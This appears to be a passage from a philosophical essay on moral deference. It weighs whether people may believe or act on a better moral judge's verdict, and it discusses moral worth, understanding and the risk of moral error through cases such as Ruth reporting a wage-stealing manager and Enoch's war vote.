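Howell considers the objection that people who keep asking others what to do are not doing their job. He compares them to a surgeon who relies on a medical textbook and isn't much of a surgeon, however flawlessly he uses it. But Howell doesn't see why moral thinking should be everybody's job, since we all have bodies and leave their care to doctors. A surgeon who doubts his competence can also resign without anyone complaining. Gary would gladly resign as a moral thinker, but he can't stop acting. "The least I can do," he says, "is ensure that I am acting correctly". This defends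 what Gary does better than what he believes, since nothing forces him to hold an opinion on every question he puts to the app.

Fileva offers a reason why Gary may not resign. She argues that people in Western societies regard the search for moral truth as a joint undertaking, much like democratic government. Every competent adult has a duty, not merely a right, to take part. The duty covers intuitions as well as arguments, because if someone finds a conclusion counterintuitive, that is some evidence against it. In physics, by contrast, we expect to do better by leaving the work to specialists. That is why you may let a friend calculate the tip but shouldn't simply let her decide for you whether a war is just. Knutzen makes a related point about correcting mistaken moral norms. When people think independently, more minds work on a problem, a variety of views is preserved, and one person's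 mistake is less likely to spread through copying.

This seems to be an objection to not thinking, and Fileva separates thinking from acting. A private who obeys an order he considers wrong gives up some independence in action but keeps his own judgment. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the soldiers Williams and Bates are ready to fight for the king but refuse to say whether his cause is just. According to Fileva, they would do their part fully if they made up their minds about the war and said so if they thought it unjust. They could apparently do that and still fight. A person who follows a friend's advice but says why she disagrees with it adds more to the discussion than one who adopts the friend's view and repeats it.

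But actions also carry information. Fileva notes that when dissenters speak up even though it harms them, they give others evidence that something may be wrong. A soldier who refuses to fight presumably gives stronger evidence than one who grumbles and fights. If half the doctors in a hospital doubt their ethical adviser but all of them follow the advice, nobody can tell from their conduct that any had doubts. Part of the objection therefore applies to action, but that part concerns the effect of many people deferring, and one more person deferring makes little difference.

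Fileva also thinks that a life of deference may lack dignity. She quotes the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted the wisdom of an employer who turned out to be misguided. At the end he says that he can't even claim to have made his own mistakes. He regrets how he spent his life, not just what he believed. But he had deferred for years, and he would probably have lost little dignity by taking a wise friend's advice once. Fileva adds that our unease about moral deference depends on commitments that not every society shares. Some religious and traditional communities encourage such deference, though she argues that they risk becoming repressive and are more likely to get moral questions wrong.

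### The ideal of an independent moral agent

Knutzen starts from how we bring up children. Parents want their children to get moral questions right, but also to see why. They may be a little disappointed if a child has simply absorbed a correct moral idea at school. Knutzen bases this ideal on four values that are less demanding than moral understanding: the correction of mistaken norms, justification, participation and competence at moral reasoning. He doesn't base it on understanding because understanding is hard to achieve. If it were the only thing at stake, people with little chance of achieving it would have almost no reason to think for themselves.

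Justification seems to matter more for action than for belief. In Knutzen's example, Tammy is a vegetarian because Sam told her that eating meat is wrong, and when people ask her why, she can only honestly answer that Sam told her so. Her answer is disappointing, but it doesn't give anyone much of a grievance. Now suppose a manager dismisses an employee because a wise colleague told her it was right. The employee wants to know why, and "my colleague is usually right" is a poor answer. If the manager isn't convinced herself, she can't even say that she thinks the dismissal is right.

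This is a reason against the single act, and it applies fully to someone who acts without believing, but it isn't decisive. The employee would probably rather keep his job without an explanation than lose it unjustly with one, and the manager could ask her colleague for his reasons and pass them on.

To explain participation, Knutzen imagines a society with pointless rules, such as hopping on one foot at the bus stop, and harsh penalties for breaking them. People there would obey without any idea why. Moral rules do have a point, but a person who follows them without seeing it participates only superficially, whether or not she believes in them.

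The argument about competence is different. Knutzen compares a person's moral beliefs to a map she uses to work out new cases. Someone who fills it in by deferring has a fuller map but can explain less of it, so it doesn't help her much with unfamiliar cases. Someone who acts on a verdict without believing it leaves that part blank. She learns no more about morality than the believer does, but she can see where the gap is.

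Knutzen says that occasional deference doesn't seriously threaten these values, especially if the person thinks about the question later. He also compares moral agents to parents. Someone else might raise your children better, but this isn't a decisive reason to hand them over. The comparison works best where the people who bear the risk also benefit from the relationship, as children usually do from being with their parents. It works less well for the dismissed employee, who gets very little out of his manager's independence of mind.

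### Can anyone tell who judges better?

All of these objections can grant that the adviser judges better. A different worry is that nobody can know this. This is the *credentials problem* of how a non-expert could identify a moral expert. McGrath's point about checking an adviser's record seems to leave a dilemma, since you can check the record only if you can judge the cases yourself, and then you don't need the adviser.

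Howell has several replies. You might be a good judge of some moral questions, find that a friend answers those well, and then defer to her about others. You can also learn from other people that someone is reliable, which is how most of us know which scientists to trust. Some scientific experts are hard to check too, because only a few colleagues could evaluate their work. And we can't always demand proof that a source is reliable before learning from it, because we would need a second source to confirm the first, a third to confirm the second, and so on. We ask strangers for directions and believe them unless something seems wrong.

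Fileva agrees that there are no degrees or certificates in moral expertise, but she thinks we only need people who are more reliable than we are on the matter in question, and that most of us know some. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, also treats whom to trust as partly a matter of contingent fact, so the answer may vary with the person and the adviser.

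Other epistemic objections appeal to high stakes, manipulation or disagreement. Howell answers that high stakes don't set moral questions apart, since some matter little, such as whether it is wrong to burp at the table, while some non-moral questions matter a great deal, such as whether the rivets in an aeroplane's wing will hold. People also have motives to mislead us about climate change, but we should still listen to climate scientists. Howell notes, as Davia and Palmira do, that deference looks no better where nearly everyone agrees. And if disagreement ruled out learning from moral experts, it might also mean that there were no moral experts, because their own intuitions would be just as suspect.

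Howell concludes that these difficulties can't fully explain what is wrong with moral deference. But where they arise, they count against acting as well as believing. If Eleanor has no idea whether her friend judges better than she does, she has no more reason to follow her friend's advice than to believe it. If two equally good judges give her opposite advice, their verdicts more or less cancel out.

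The objections based on character and independence don't always count equally against belief and action, because it can take less evidence to justify acting on a verdict than believing it. Suppose your sister has been right about slightly more family quarrels than you have, and she says you treated your brother unfairly. Her verdict may not justify believing that you did, but it could justify apologising to him.

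## Does a right action done on another's word deserve credit?

Suppose you apologise to your brother because your sister says, rightly, that you should. Some pessimists think you deserve less credit than if you had seen for yourself that you treated him unfairly, and perhaps none. This argument is already about action, so it doesn't need to be extended from belief.

Kant explained this kind of credit, an action's moral worth, with two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change. One does it out of duty and the other because cheating would be bad for business, and only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but she thinks his action lacks moral worth too. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

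1. A right action has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. Someone who does the right thing purely on another's word does not do it for those reasons.
3. So a right action done purely on another's word has no moral worth.

McGrath draws a milder conclusion, saying only that failing to understand why an action is right "detracts from the status" of what one does (quoted in Sliwa).

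To test the premises, suppose that Ruth and Martin manage the same restaurant. Ruth discovers that Martin has been making the trainees do half an hour of unpaid cleaning each night after they clock out. When she confronts him, he promises to stop. He will probably lose his job if she reports him, and she can't decide whether his promise is enough. She asks her friend Nora, who has often judged such matters better than Ruth has. Nora knows no facts that Ruth lacks, but she says that Ruth must report him. Ruth does so solely because Nora said she must. Nora is right, because the restaurant still owes the trainees months of pay and they are too afraid of Martin to ask for it. Ruth knows about the missing pay but doesn't see that it settles the matter.

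### What Ruth doesn't understand

Hills would say that Ruth lacks moral understanding. On her account, a person who understands why a moral claim is true can normally do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is true;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. draw the conclusion from the reasons for it;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case from the reasons that apply there;
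5. supply the right reasons when she starts from the conclusion;
6. do the same for a similar case.

Ruth had the reasons but couldn't draw the conclusion from them, so she lacks at least the third ability. She would probably also struggle to decide what to do about a manager who skims the tips.

Sliwa objects that a friend can tell us why something is wrong as well as that it is wrong. Nora could have added, "because the trainees are still short of their pay." But Hills distinguishes understanding why from merely knowing why. Ruth could know Nora's reason and repeat it without being able to handle the case of the tips. Hills therefore compares understanding to know-how, which takes practice to acquire. This seems right, though it leaves Sliwa another reply. Students need textbooks and lectures to understand physics, even though reading a textbook isn't enough, and moral testimony might likewise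 be a step towards moral understanding. In that case, the value of understanding is no reason to avoid testimony.

Philip Nickel also thinks that we should act from understanding, and he bases this on what he calls the *recognition requirement*. Boyd explains in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that, under this requirement, a person who acts well must recognise what morality requires. Moral considerations must play a role in her own thinking, either while she deliberates or in forming the states of mind that lead her to act. In Nickel's example, a friend asks you for a loan to pay his rent, and you worry that he will spend it on drugs. Your mother says you should lend him the money only once he has got his life together, so you refuse. If he asks you why, "because my mother told me so" is hardly a satisfying answer.

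Nickel infers that morality requires us to act from an understanding of the relevant moral claims. This is a stronger conclusion than Hills's, since it suggests that people who act without understanding fail to meet a requirement, as well as missing out on credit. But the inference is doubtful. If Ruth believes Nora, she recognises that she is required to report Martin, though she doesn't see why. She was also thinking about moral considerations before she asked anyone, because she was worried about both Martin and the trainees. Nickel needs a further reason to say this isn't enough. His view is more plausible if Ruth reports Martin while still doubting that she has to, because then she doesn't even recognise the requirement.

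### Two theories of moral worth

The first premise is more controversial than Kant's shopkeeper example suggests. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, divide theories of moral worth into two camps. One holds that an agent earns credit by doing the right thing *because it is right*, and the other that she earns it by acting on the *features that make it right*, such as the fact that it will get the trainees paid.

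Both camps agree that nobody earns credit for doing the right thing by accident. Tal and Tierney imagine a professor who gives her students generous extensions during a pandemic, which is the right thing to do. If she does it to get good student evaluations, her selfish motive led her to the right action only by luck. The camps disagree if she does it because she cares about her students' well-being, but believes it is wrong because it breaks university rules. Nomy Arpaly, from the features camp, would give her full credit, while Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King, from the rightness camp, would give her none.

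Each camp accuses the other of giving credit to the wrong people. *From duty for the right reasons* (Toppinen 2018) recounts Sliwa's example of Jean, who gives a friend a lift to spare her the embarrassment of being late for an important meeting. Sliwa thinks it is a fluke that Jean does the right thing, because the same wish could lead her to murder her friend's embarrassing ex-boyfriend. Toppinen suggests that the lift may be right because it helps the friend without seriously harming anyone else, and that someone who cares about that won't readily commit murder. Michael Smith, on the other side, objects that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the people they love, and that someone who cares only about doing what is right has a kind of fetish.

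Smith's complaint doesn't fit Ruth very well. She asked Nora because she cared about both the trainees and Martin and couldn't tell what to do given both concerns. When someone's other concerns conflict, wanting to do the right thing seems a healthy motive.

The first premise comes from the features camp, but even this camp doesn't fully support Hills. On Hills's account, the professor who thinks she is doing wrong can't understand why her action is right, because she would first have to judge that it is right. Yet Arpaly gives her credit. Arpaly would presumably also give Ruth credit if she had reported Martin out of simple sympathy for the trainees while thinking herself disloyal. Acting for the right reasons may therefore take less understanding than Hills supposes. This doesn't show that Ruth deserves credit when she acts solely on Nora's word, but it means that the case against her has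 to rest on her reasons for acting, not on her inability to explain them.

### Is it enough to know that the act is right?

Sliwa rejects the first premise. In later work that Toppinen discusses, as do Tal and Tierney, she argues that a right action has moral worth if and only if it is motivated by both a concern to do what is right and knowledge that this is the right thing to do. Her example is Anna, whose alcoholic sister has lost her job, is behind on her rent and asks Anna for a "loan". Anna doesn't want her sister to become homeless, but wonders whether she will seek treatment only if she feels the full consequences of her drinking. Anna also has a family of her own and not much money. She asks a friend with good judgment, who says she shouldn't pay, and Anna takes the advice. Sliwa thinks that Anna deserves credit, although she doesn't act for the reasons that make her refusal right.

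Ruth can earn full credit in the same way if she believes Nora and wants to do the right thing. Pessimists such as Hills, who accept that testimony can give people moral knowledge, cannot easily deny that Ruth knows she should report Martin. They have to argue that knowing what is right, and doing it for that reason, is not enough for full credit.

But on Sliwa's account, people who act without believing get no such credit. One can't know something without believing it, so if Ruth reports Martin while still unconvinced, she fails the knowledge requirement. Johnson King says that an act has moral worth if it is a case of deliberately doing the right thing, which doesn't require knowledge. However, Tal and Tierney take her to mean that the agent must at least believe the act is right, which Ruth doesn't. Belief may not be necessary, though. A darts player can try to hit the bull's-eye without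 believing that she will, and if she hits it through skill, we don't put it down to luck. Ruth is likewise trying to do the right thing, and asking Nora is a sensible way to improve her chances.

An argument in Sliwa's earlier paper suits the unconvinced Ruth better. Sliwa says that when we are unsure what is right, we have moral reason to settle the question in the way most likely to give the right answer. Someone who asks a better-placed friend for that reason, and trusts the answer, is doing the right thing for the right reason and understands why she should do it. Sliwa is thinking of people who go on to believe their friends. But Ruth can see why she ought to rely on Nora's judgment even if she can't see why she ought to report Martin, and she deserves some credit for relying on it. A pessimist could grant her this credit for taking good advice and still insist that she gets none for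 helping the trainees.

### Combining the two theories

Tal and Tierney think both camps are partly right. They start from wrong actions, which most writers on moral worth have neglected, and argue that wanting to do harm and wanting to do wrong can each affect how much blame a person deserves. They infer that caring about what makes an action right and caring about its being right can each affect how much credit a person deserves for doing it. This doesn't settle whether either motive is necessary or sufficient for credit. Keshav Singh's theory requires both, while Jessica Isserow and Douglas Portmore each hold that either can be enough without the other.

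If Ruth believes Nora and reports Martin because it is right, she earns credit on Isserow's and Portmore's theories. On Singh's, she earns it only if the trainees' missing pay was also among her reasons. Tal and Tierney's own view allows that she gets some credit but would have got more if concern about the missing pay had moved her too. That is close to McGrath's milder conclusion, and it seems the most natural view of Ruth. It is hard to believe that she deserves no more credit than a manager who reports Martin to get his job.

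Toppinen thinks the two theories are harder to combine than this suggests. We normally suppose that when someone acts on a belief, what she believes is her reason for acting. So if Ruth reports Martin because she believes it is right, her reason is that it is right, which is a different reason from the trainees' missing pay. Toppinen suggests that the conflict largely disappears if moral beliefs don't represent facts the way beliefs about colours or prices do. But he still finds it plausible that an agent has to act for the reasons that make her action right, so this wouldn't help Ruth much.

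### Is the friend's advice one of the reasons?

Julia Markovits, who is in the features camp, accepts the first premise but rejects the second. According to Hills, she argues that the right thing for you to do depends on your evidence. If your doctor has good evidence that a medicine will work, she has good reason to prescribe it, even if it turns out to have unexpected side effects. Once she tells you to take it, you have good reason to take it, and if you do so for that reason, you do the right thing for the right reason. Similarly, Nora's advice would be part of what makes it right for Ruth to report Martin.

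Hills replies that this makes it hard to see how the doctor's action differs from the patient's, or Nora's achievement from Ruth's. That isn't a strong objection, because the doctor can have more expertise even if the patient also deserves some credit for acting sensibly. A better objection is that the restaurant owed the trainees their pay before Nora said anything. Her advice is evidence that Ruth should report Martin, but it doesn't seem to be what makes reporting him right, just as a thermometer doesn't make the room warm. Someone who thinks that rightness depends on the agent's evidence will reject this comparison, so Markovits's argument depends on whether that view is correct.

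Toppinen mentions another way to defend Anna. Anna may not know why she should refuse her sister, but she can suppose that refusing is best for her sister, best for everyone in the long run, or right for some similar reason, and act out of concern for whichever it is. Toppinen therefore suggests that the first premise might be loosened, so that an agent may act either for reasons that make her action right or for reasons that are good evidence that it is right. Ruth could then earn credit for reporting Martin because of Nora's advice, perhaps even without fully believing it, since people can act on evidence that hasn't convinced them.

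This would explain why what else Ruth cares about matters so much. If she wants the trainees to get what they deserve and thinks Nora can tell her how to treat them fairly, her report indirectly expresses concern for them. It doesn't express that concern if she only wants to avoid being in the wrong and would have reported the trainees just as readily on Nora's word.

### Can testimony produce understanding?

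Boyd accepts that moral worth requires understanding but thinks testimony can supply it. He points out that listeners always contribute something of their own, if only by making sense of what they hear. When a listener's existing beliefs play a significant part in what she learns, he calls the testimony *cooperative*. For example, Sascha thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent animals and can explain why. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister Audrey tells him he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart. He connects this to what he already understands, and now he understands why he shouldn't eat cuttlefish.

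Audrey tells Sascha a fact about cuttlefish, so pessimists shouldn't worry about him. Boyd has a better example in Sarah, a child who knows it is wrong to hit her sister because it hurts her sister, but who hasn't thought about her brother's pain. She hits him, and her mother tells her this is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Sarah can then apply the reasons she already has to her brother.

Boyd says that Sarah's new understanding still depends on her mother's word, because she would lose it if she came to distrust her mother. That seems unlikely, since Sarah no longer needs her mother's authority once she has realised that her brother feels pain too. In later work, Hills separates *transmission*, in which a listener gets second-hand knowledge from testimony, from *propagation*, a method of teaching that gives the listener first-hand knowledge. Sarah's case looks more like propagation,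 which pessimists don't object to.

Nora could have helped Ruth in this way by saying, "It's just like the supplier who was paying his drivers late." If Ruth remembered why she had reported the supplier, she might have seen why she should report Martin. But then she wouldn't have acted solely on Nora's word. Boyd leaves open whether something is wrong with purely deferential testimony, so his argument shows how Ruth could have earned more credit, but not that she earned it.

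He also has a sensible reply to anyone who thinks Ruth must work everything out alone. Nobody forms moral beliefs without relying on family and friends, and it would be absurd to deny someone credit because she did only 49% of the thinking.

### Acting together

In *Moral advice and joint agency* (2018), Wiland grants for the sake of argument that acting on moral testimony lacks moral worth, but he thinks that acting on moral *advice* can have it. As he uses the terms, someone who gives testimony wants you to believe something, and you trust the testimony by believing it. Someone who gives advice wants you to do something, and you trust the advice, roughly, by doing what the adviser says.

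In Wiland's example, you are on a trolley that will kill five people unless you turn it, in which case it will kill one. You know all the relevant facts but can't decide. Sophie, who is sitting next to you with injured arms, firmly advises you to turn, and you do. Wiland assumes that this is right and that Sophie sees why. You didn't act for the right reason yourself, because you didn't grasp it, and Sophie didn't turn the trolley. But Wiland says that together you saved five people and did the right thing for the right reason, so your joint action has moral worth.

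Wiland argues that people can act together even if one of them only gives directions. A conductor is part of the orchestra even though he doesn't play a note. Wiland also appeals to United States law, under which a person who counsels someone to commit a federal crime is punishable as if he had committed it himself. If Homer orders Barney to rob Moe's bar, Homer is guilty of robbery if Barney does it, but not if Barney ignores him. Wiland thinks the best explanation is that in the first case they robbed the bar together, and that the same goes for advisers.

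Homer's guilt has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require that he and Barney form a joint agent. He can't be guilty of a robbery that never happened, and when it does happen he is guilty because he meant it to and helped bring it about. The comparison with the orchestra is more persuasive, but it raises a difficulty about credit. An orchestra can give a wonderful performance even if the second clarinettist is mediocre, and his share of the applause doesn't make him a better player. Similarly, Ruth and Nora may together have reported Martin for the right reason, but Wiland accepts that the person who takes the advice, considered alone, lacks that reason. His account therefore doesn't settle how much credit Ruth herself deserves.

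Wiland also limits his claim to cases where an adviser gives firm advice and stays around to help, and the other person acts on the advice soon after hearing it. Nora would qualify if she sat with Ruth while Ruth wrote the report. Wiland is unsure about longer gaps, as when a man follows his dead grandfather's advice about retirement.

Still, his proposal suits action deference unusually well. On his account, trusting advice is doing something, so Ruth might act jointly with Nora even if she remained unconvinced. Jones and Schroeter (2014) also connect deference with joint action. They think people easily overlook the importance of limited deference if they forget that members of a moral community must act together as well as inquire into what is right.

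If Nora shares the credit when things go well, she should presumably share the blame when they go badly, and Wiland thinks this helps explain why people are reluctant to give advice. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills asks whether someone who trusts moral testimony can pass the blame, or demands for a justification, to the speaker. She too arrives at an account of shared agency. But Ruth shouldn't expect to pass on all the blame, because she chose to rely on Nora and she wrote the report.

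### Why credit might matter

Even if all these replies fail and Ruth deserves no credit, it doesn't follow that she should have acted differently. Kant's profit-minded shopkeeper gets no credit for giving the right change, but he should still give it. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), makes a similar point about belief. Even if understanding is better than mere knowledge, disregarding reliable testimony may not bring us any closer to it.

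Sliwa asks what a person would gain by refusing to rely on a friend. Suppose Ruth ignores Nora, thinks the matter over and happens to reach the right answer. Sliwa would blame her for risking other people's wages when she could have relied on someone more likely to be right, even if she also deserved some praise. Ruth may have understood too little to perform a fully worthy action, in which case the obstacle was her ignorance rather than Nora's advice.

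Sliwa adds that it would be even worse to ignore reliable advice to keep one's own action worthy. If Ruth told the trainees that she knew she should probably report Martin, but waited three months so that she could do it for the right reasons, they would rightly feel that she had been thinking about herself. She couldn't be sure of earning the credit, either, since she might be no wiser after three months.

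The pessimists' best answer is that nobody should think of moral worth as a prize. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's remark that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", rather than someone who merely has access to one. Ruth can want to be like that without caring about credit. Suppose a father remembers his daughter's birthday only because his phone reminds him. He should buy her a present, but if he loves her he will be sorry he needed the reminder, and not because he wanted praise for his memory. Similarly, if Ruth cares about the trainees, it should bother her that she knew about their missing pay but couldn't see what she owed them.

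This answer explains why pessimists care about moral worth, and it gives Ruth a reason to wish she had seen the point for herself, whether or not she believed Nora. But it gives her little reason to delay her report, let alone decide against it. If she were choosing in January which charity to support in December, she would have good reason to think it through herself first. But the trainees are still waiting for their wages, so it is a reason to ask Nora to explain after the report is in.

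## Is it reckless to ignore a better moral judge?

Ruth had little reason to hold back her report until she understood why it was right. Enoch (2014) goes further in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, claiming that people in her position can have a duty to do what the better judge says. Dowding (2023) quotes Enoch's main example at length in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*.

Enoch imagines that whenever fighting breaks out in the Middle East, he goes along with Israeli public opinion and thinks the war is justified in principle. Within a couple of weeks he becomes much more critical and ashamed of his earlier view. His colleague Alon makes the same criticisms from the first day. When another conflict begins, Enoch studies the facts and concludes that his country is mostly in the right, but Alon tells him the war is wrong. Alon knows no relevant facts that Enoch lacks. Enoch thinks that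 if he had to cast the deciding vote on funding the war, he should believe Alon and vote against it.

The argument behind the example goes roughly as follows:

1. Other things equal, people must keep the risk that they will do wrong as low as possible.
2. Sometimes they have good reason to think that another person's verdict is more likely to be right than their own, so following it would lower this risk.
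3. Sometimes other things are equal, or near enough.
4. So people must sometimes follow another person's verdict instead of their own.

A driver who runs red lights does wrong even on days when she hits nobody, because she has a duty to keep the risk to others low. Enoch thinks this duty also covers the risk of a moral mistake. If he ignores Alon, he exposes other people to a "higher-than-need risk of being wronged" (quoted in Dowding). In *Moral Deference*, a summary of the paper, he adds that deferring to a moral expert can be admirable as well as obligatory.

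Some pessimists accept much of this. Knutzen grants that refusing to defer can be reckless and finds Enoch's reasoning "especially compelling". Howell, with the same risk in mind, concedes that deferring is often the right thing to do.

### How much safer is it to follow the better judge?

To see how much difference a better judge can make, suppose Ruth and Nora face a hundred questions like whether to report Martin. Each has a yes-or-no answer, and yes and no are right equally often. Ruth gets 70 right and Nora gets 90. Their errors are independent, so Nora is no more likely to err on the questions Ruth gets wrong than on the others. On average, the results would be as follows.

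| | Ruth is right | Ruth is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nora is right | 63 | 27 |
| Nora is wrong | 7 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and Nora is right on 27, or about 79%. If Ruth always followed Nora, she would do wrong 10 times instead of 30. She would also make seven mistakes that she would have avoided on her own, and her better overall record might not comfort the people she wronged by making them.

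Nora is the safer guide even if her errors and Ruth's aren't independent. She gets 20 more questions right than Ruth does, and they score the same whenever they agree, so she must be right 20 more times than Ruth when they disagree. With these scores, Nora would be right in at least 75% of their disagreements. If she were only Ruth's equal, like the advisers whom Davia and Palmira discuss, each would be right in half of them, and Ruth would gain nothing by deferring.

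It matters more that the scores are averages, because Ruth should go by who judges better on the question at hand. She may answer 70% of moral questions correctly, but 99% of those she finds completely obvious. If Nora told her that it was fine to beat the trainees, Ruth should conclude that something had gone wrong with Nora.

### Does Alon judge better?

Nobody keeps score of moral judgments in this way, and people might doubt that anyone is a better judge. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, thinks some people obviously are. Even if everyone is equally capable of learning about morality, some people have learned more than others. Children rightly defer to their parents, and it would be very odd if the gap in moral knowledge vanished the day the children came of age.

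Enoch's evidence about Alon is that Enoch has always eventually come to share his view. Dowding agrees that Enoch should vote against the war, but he doesn't think this record makes Alon a moral expert. He thinks Alon is just more level-headed, and that Enoch is using Alon's view to predict what he himself will think once he has calmed down.

That may be a fair description of Alon, but it doesn't affect the risk argument. If you are drunk and your friend is sober, she should drive, even if you are the better driver on other days. Enoch's argument requires only that Alon is more likely to be right today. But Dowding's point does limit how far the example generalises. Someone who never comes to share her adviser's views can't use her own later judgment as evidence that he is reliable. Enoch says she might have other evidence, such as the adviser's reliability in similar areas. Dowding replies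 that without examples it is hard to see what this evidence could be, apart from evidence that he handles information better or is less easily swayed.

Alon's record has a further problem. Enoch says that he himself goes along with the prevailing opinion at first, and that critical voices grow louder as a war goes on. When he comes round to Alon's view two weeks later, he may just be following the prevailing opinion again. And if Alon condemns every war on the first day, he could have built the same record without thinking carefully about any of them.

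Ruth could have similar doubts about Nora. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that Nora's record is luck and that Nora is only guessing, which would make her right half the time. Ruth should then expect Nora to be right about 74% of all questions (60% of 90 plus 40% of 50). When they disagree, the chance that Nora is right falls to 0.222/(0.222 + 0.182), or about 55%. This already takes into account that Ruth would disagree with a guesser more often than with a good judge, so a disagreement raises the chance that Nora is guessing from 40% to about 50%. Following Nora would prevent only four mistakes per hundred questions instead of twenty. If Ruth had initially put the chance that Nora was guessing at 50%, she would have had no reason to prefer Nora's verdict to her own.

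So a modest doubt about the adviser can remove most of the benefit of deferring. It doesn't take away all of it, and if nothing else were at stake, Ruth should still follow a judge who was 55% likely to be right. (This assumes that reporting Martin wrongly and failing to report him would be equally bad, which is often untrue of real choices.)

### Is moral recklessness wrong?

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects the argument's basic premise. He thinks there is nothing wrong with taking moral risks as such, though he accepts that it can be wrong to take risks about facts. In one of his cases, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and finds an unmarked bottle that probably contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. She would be acting very badly if she poured it in, even if it turned out to be sweetener. In another case, Martha wants a steak. She has studied the question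 and is almost sure that eating meat is permissible, and in the example she is right. Weatherson thinks she does nothing wrong by ordering the steak, although she could have avoided any moral risk by having tofu.

He holds that what people should do depends on what is actually right, not on what they think is right or what their evidence suggests. Elizabeth Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) takes the same side. On this view, if the war is justified, Enoch may vote to fund it however good Alon's record is. If the war is unjust, he should vote against it because it is unjust, whatever Alon thinks.

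Weatherson's main argument is about motives. Bruce can spend the evening at an art gallery or playing video games with friends. He would enjoy the games more, and he is nearly sure that a good life consists of health, happiness and friendship. But he wonders whether highbrow pleasures might count for more than others. Weatherson thinks it would be perverse for him to go to the gallery just in case. His motive would be his own welfare, whatever that is, instead of the things that make his life good. Similarly, Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, so if she ordered the tofu, it would be to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that is. Weatherson thinks this motive is the fetish that Michael Smith criticized.

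Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, replies that people can care about things that only might matter. If Martha thinks there is an even chance that animal suffering matters, the suffering itself can motivate her, though less than if she were sure. He adds that members of a medical review board can care about both patients' autonomy and their well-being without making a fetish of anything, even if they don't know how to weigh the two. Enoch's vote is similar, because he already cares about the people the war would kill and the people it is meant to protect, and Alon's verdict is evidence that Enoch is weighing their interests badly. Weatherson's complaint fits better when an adviser condemns something that seems to have no moral significance, such as whistling on a Tuesday, because then only the thought that whistling is wrong could motivate you.

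Weatherson also discusses the philosopher D. Moller's case about advice. Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. This seems terrible, and Weatherson thinks that's because a dean shouldn't ignore his committee and the four members may know about dangers that Frank doesn't, rather than because of moral risk. If they disagree with Frank only because they accept a philosophical theory that he rejects, Weatherson thinks he needn't give their opinion any weight.

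He has left out what a good moral judge usually offers. Nora is better than Ruth at telling how much the facts matter, though she knows no more of them and may have no theory. It is easy to agree that Frank needn't change his plans merely because four colleagues admire Kant, but much harder if those colleagues have repeatedly noticed when experiments put too great a burden on patients and Frank has repeatedly missed it.

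Weatherson also argues that rules against moral risk lead to incoherence. Suppose it is always wrong to do something that might be wrong when a safe option is available. If Martha knows this rule, and knows she isn't quite sure that eating meat is permissible, she can work out that eating it is wrong for her. But then she can't also be almost sure that it is permissible. This seems a good objection to that rule, which is close to what Catholic theologians called rigorism. Enoch can avoid the objection by treating recklessness as a separate failing. If Carla uses the bottle and it contains sweetener, she has been reckless but hasn't poisoned anyone. In the same way, Enoch could be reckless to vote for a war that turns out to be just.

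Weatherson adds that people can be unsure how to handle moral risk. One philosopher tells them to do whatever is most likely to be permissible, while another tells them to consider how bad each possible wrong would be. They would need a further rule to choose between these rules, and so on. Enoch would face an awkward version of this problem if Alon were a pessimist who told him that the war was wrong but that he must vote on his own judgment. Weatherson is right that no rule can allow for every doubt, but that doesn't show that people should never hedge. Carla shouldn't use the bottle, even though she can't settle every dispute about how to reason with probabilities.

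Weatherson borrows from Harman the example of Hannibal, a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's college education but not for his daughter's, because he sincerely believes that this is how one should treat sons and daughters. Weatherson thinks that Hannibal does wrong and should feel guilty when he realises it. Suppose that Hannibal had a sister who had often noticed unfairness to girls that he had missed, and she told him to save for both children. Weatherson can say that he should have done so because it was fair, but Hannibal couldn't see that it was fair. He could have seen that his sister was usually right about such things, and if he had followed her advice, his daughter could have gone to college.

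So people who follow better judges will more often do what is actually right, as Weatherson thinks they should. He can recommend following better judges without accepting that ignoring one is an extra wrong. But it is hard to believe that Hannibal's only wrong was treating his daughter unfairly, and that he did nothing further wrong by brushing his sister aside.

### Whose wrongs, and whose risk?

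Enoch's duty is to reduce the risk of one's *own* wrongdoing, which can seem the wrong aim. Suppose Enoch hands over his vote to a deputy who supports every war. He can then no longer vote for an unjust war himself, but the people such a war would harm are in more danger. If he does wrong by handing over his vote, that is presumably because he should be trying to protect them, not just to avoid doing wrong himself.

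Enoch's remark about exposing other people to a risk of being wronged suggests a better version of the argument. Those people can complain if he makes a mistake that he could easily have made less likely. This version also underlies the charge that refusing to defer is self-indulgent, which pessimists find hard to answer. If Enoch votes on his own judgment because he wants to be his own moral compass, other people bear the risk. He would be like a surgeon who insists on doing a difficult operation herself because she finds it fulfilling, although a better surgeon is available.

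The charge is fair against someone whose reason for not deferring is her own virtue, understanding or moral worth, but less fair if her reason is the benefit to other people. Hospitals let junior surgeons operate under supervision because future patients will need them. Today's patient may still object to being practised on, but she can't accuse the hospital of self-indulgence. Fileva and Knutzen similarly argue that society is better at finding and correcting moral mistakes when many people think for themselves.

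It is also not self-indulgent to refuse because one thinks the better judge has made a mistake. A juror who holds out against eleven others may be trying to save an innocent man from prison. If the others have better judgment than she does, she may be overconfident, and overconfidence can be just as dangerous as self-indulgence. But someone who wants to change her mind should show her that the others judge better, rather than tell her to stop thinking about herself.

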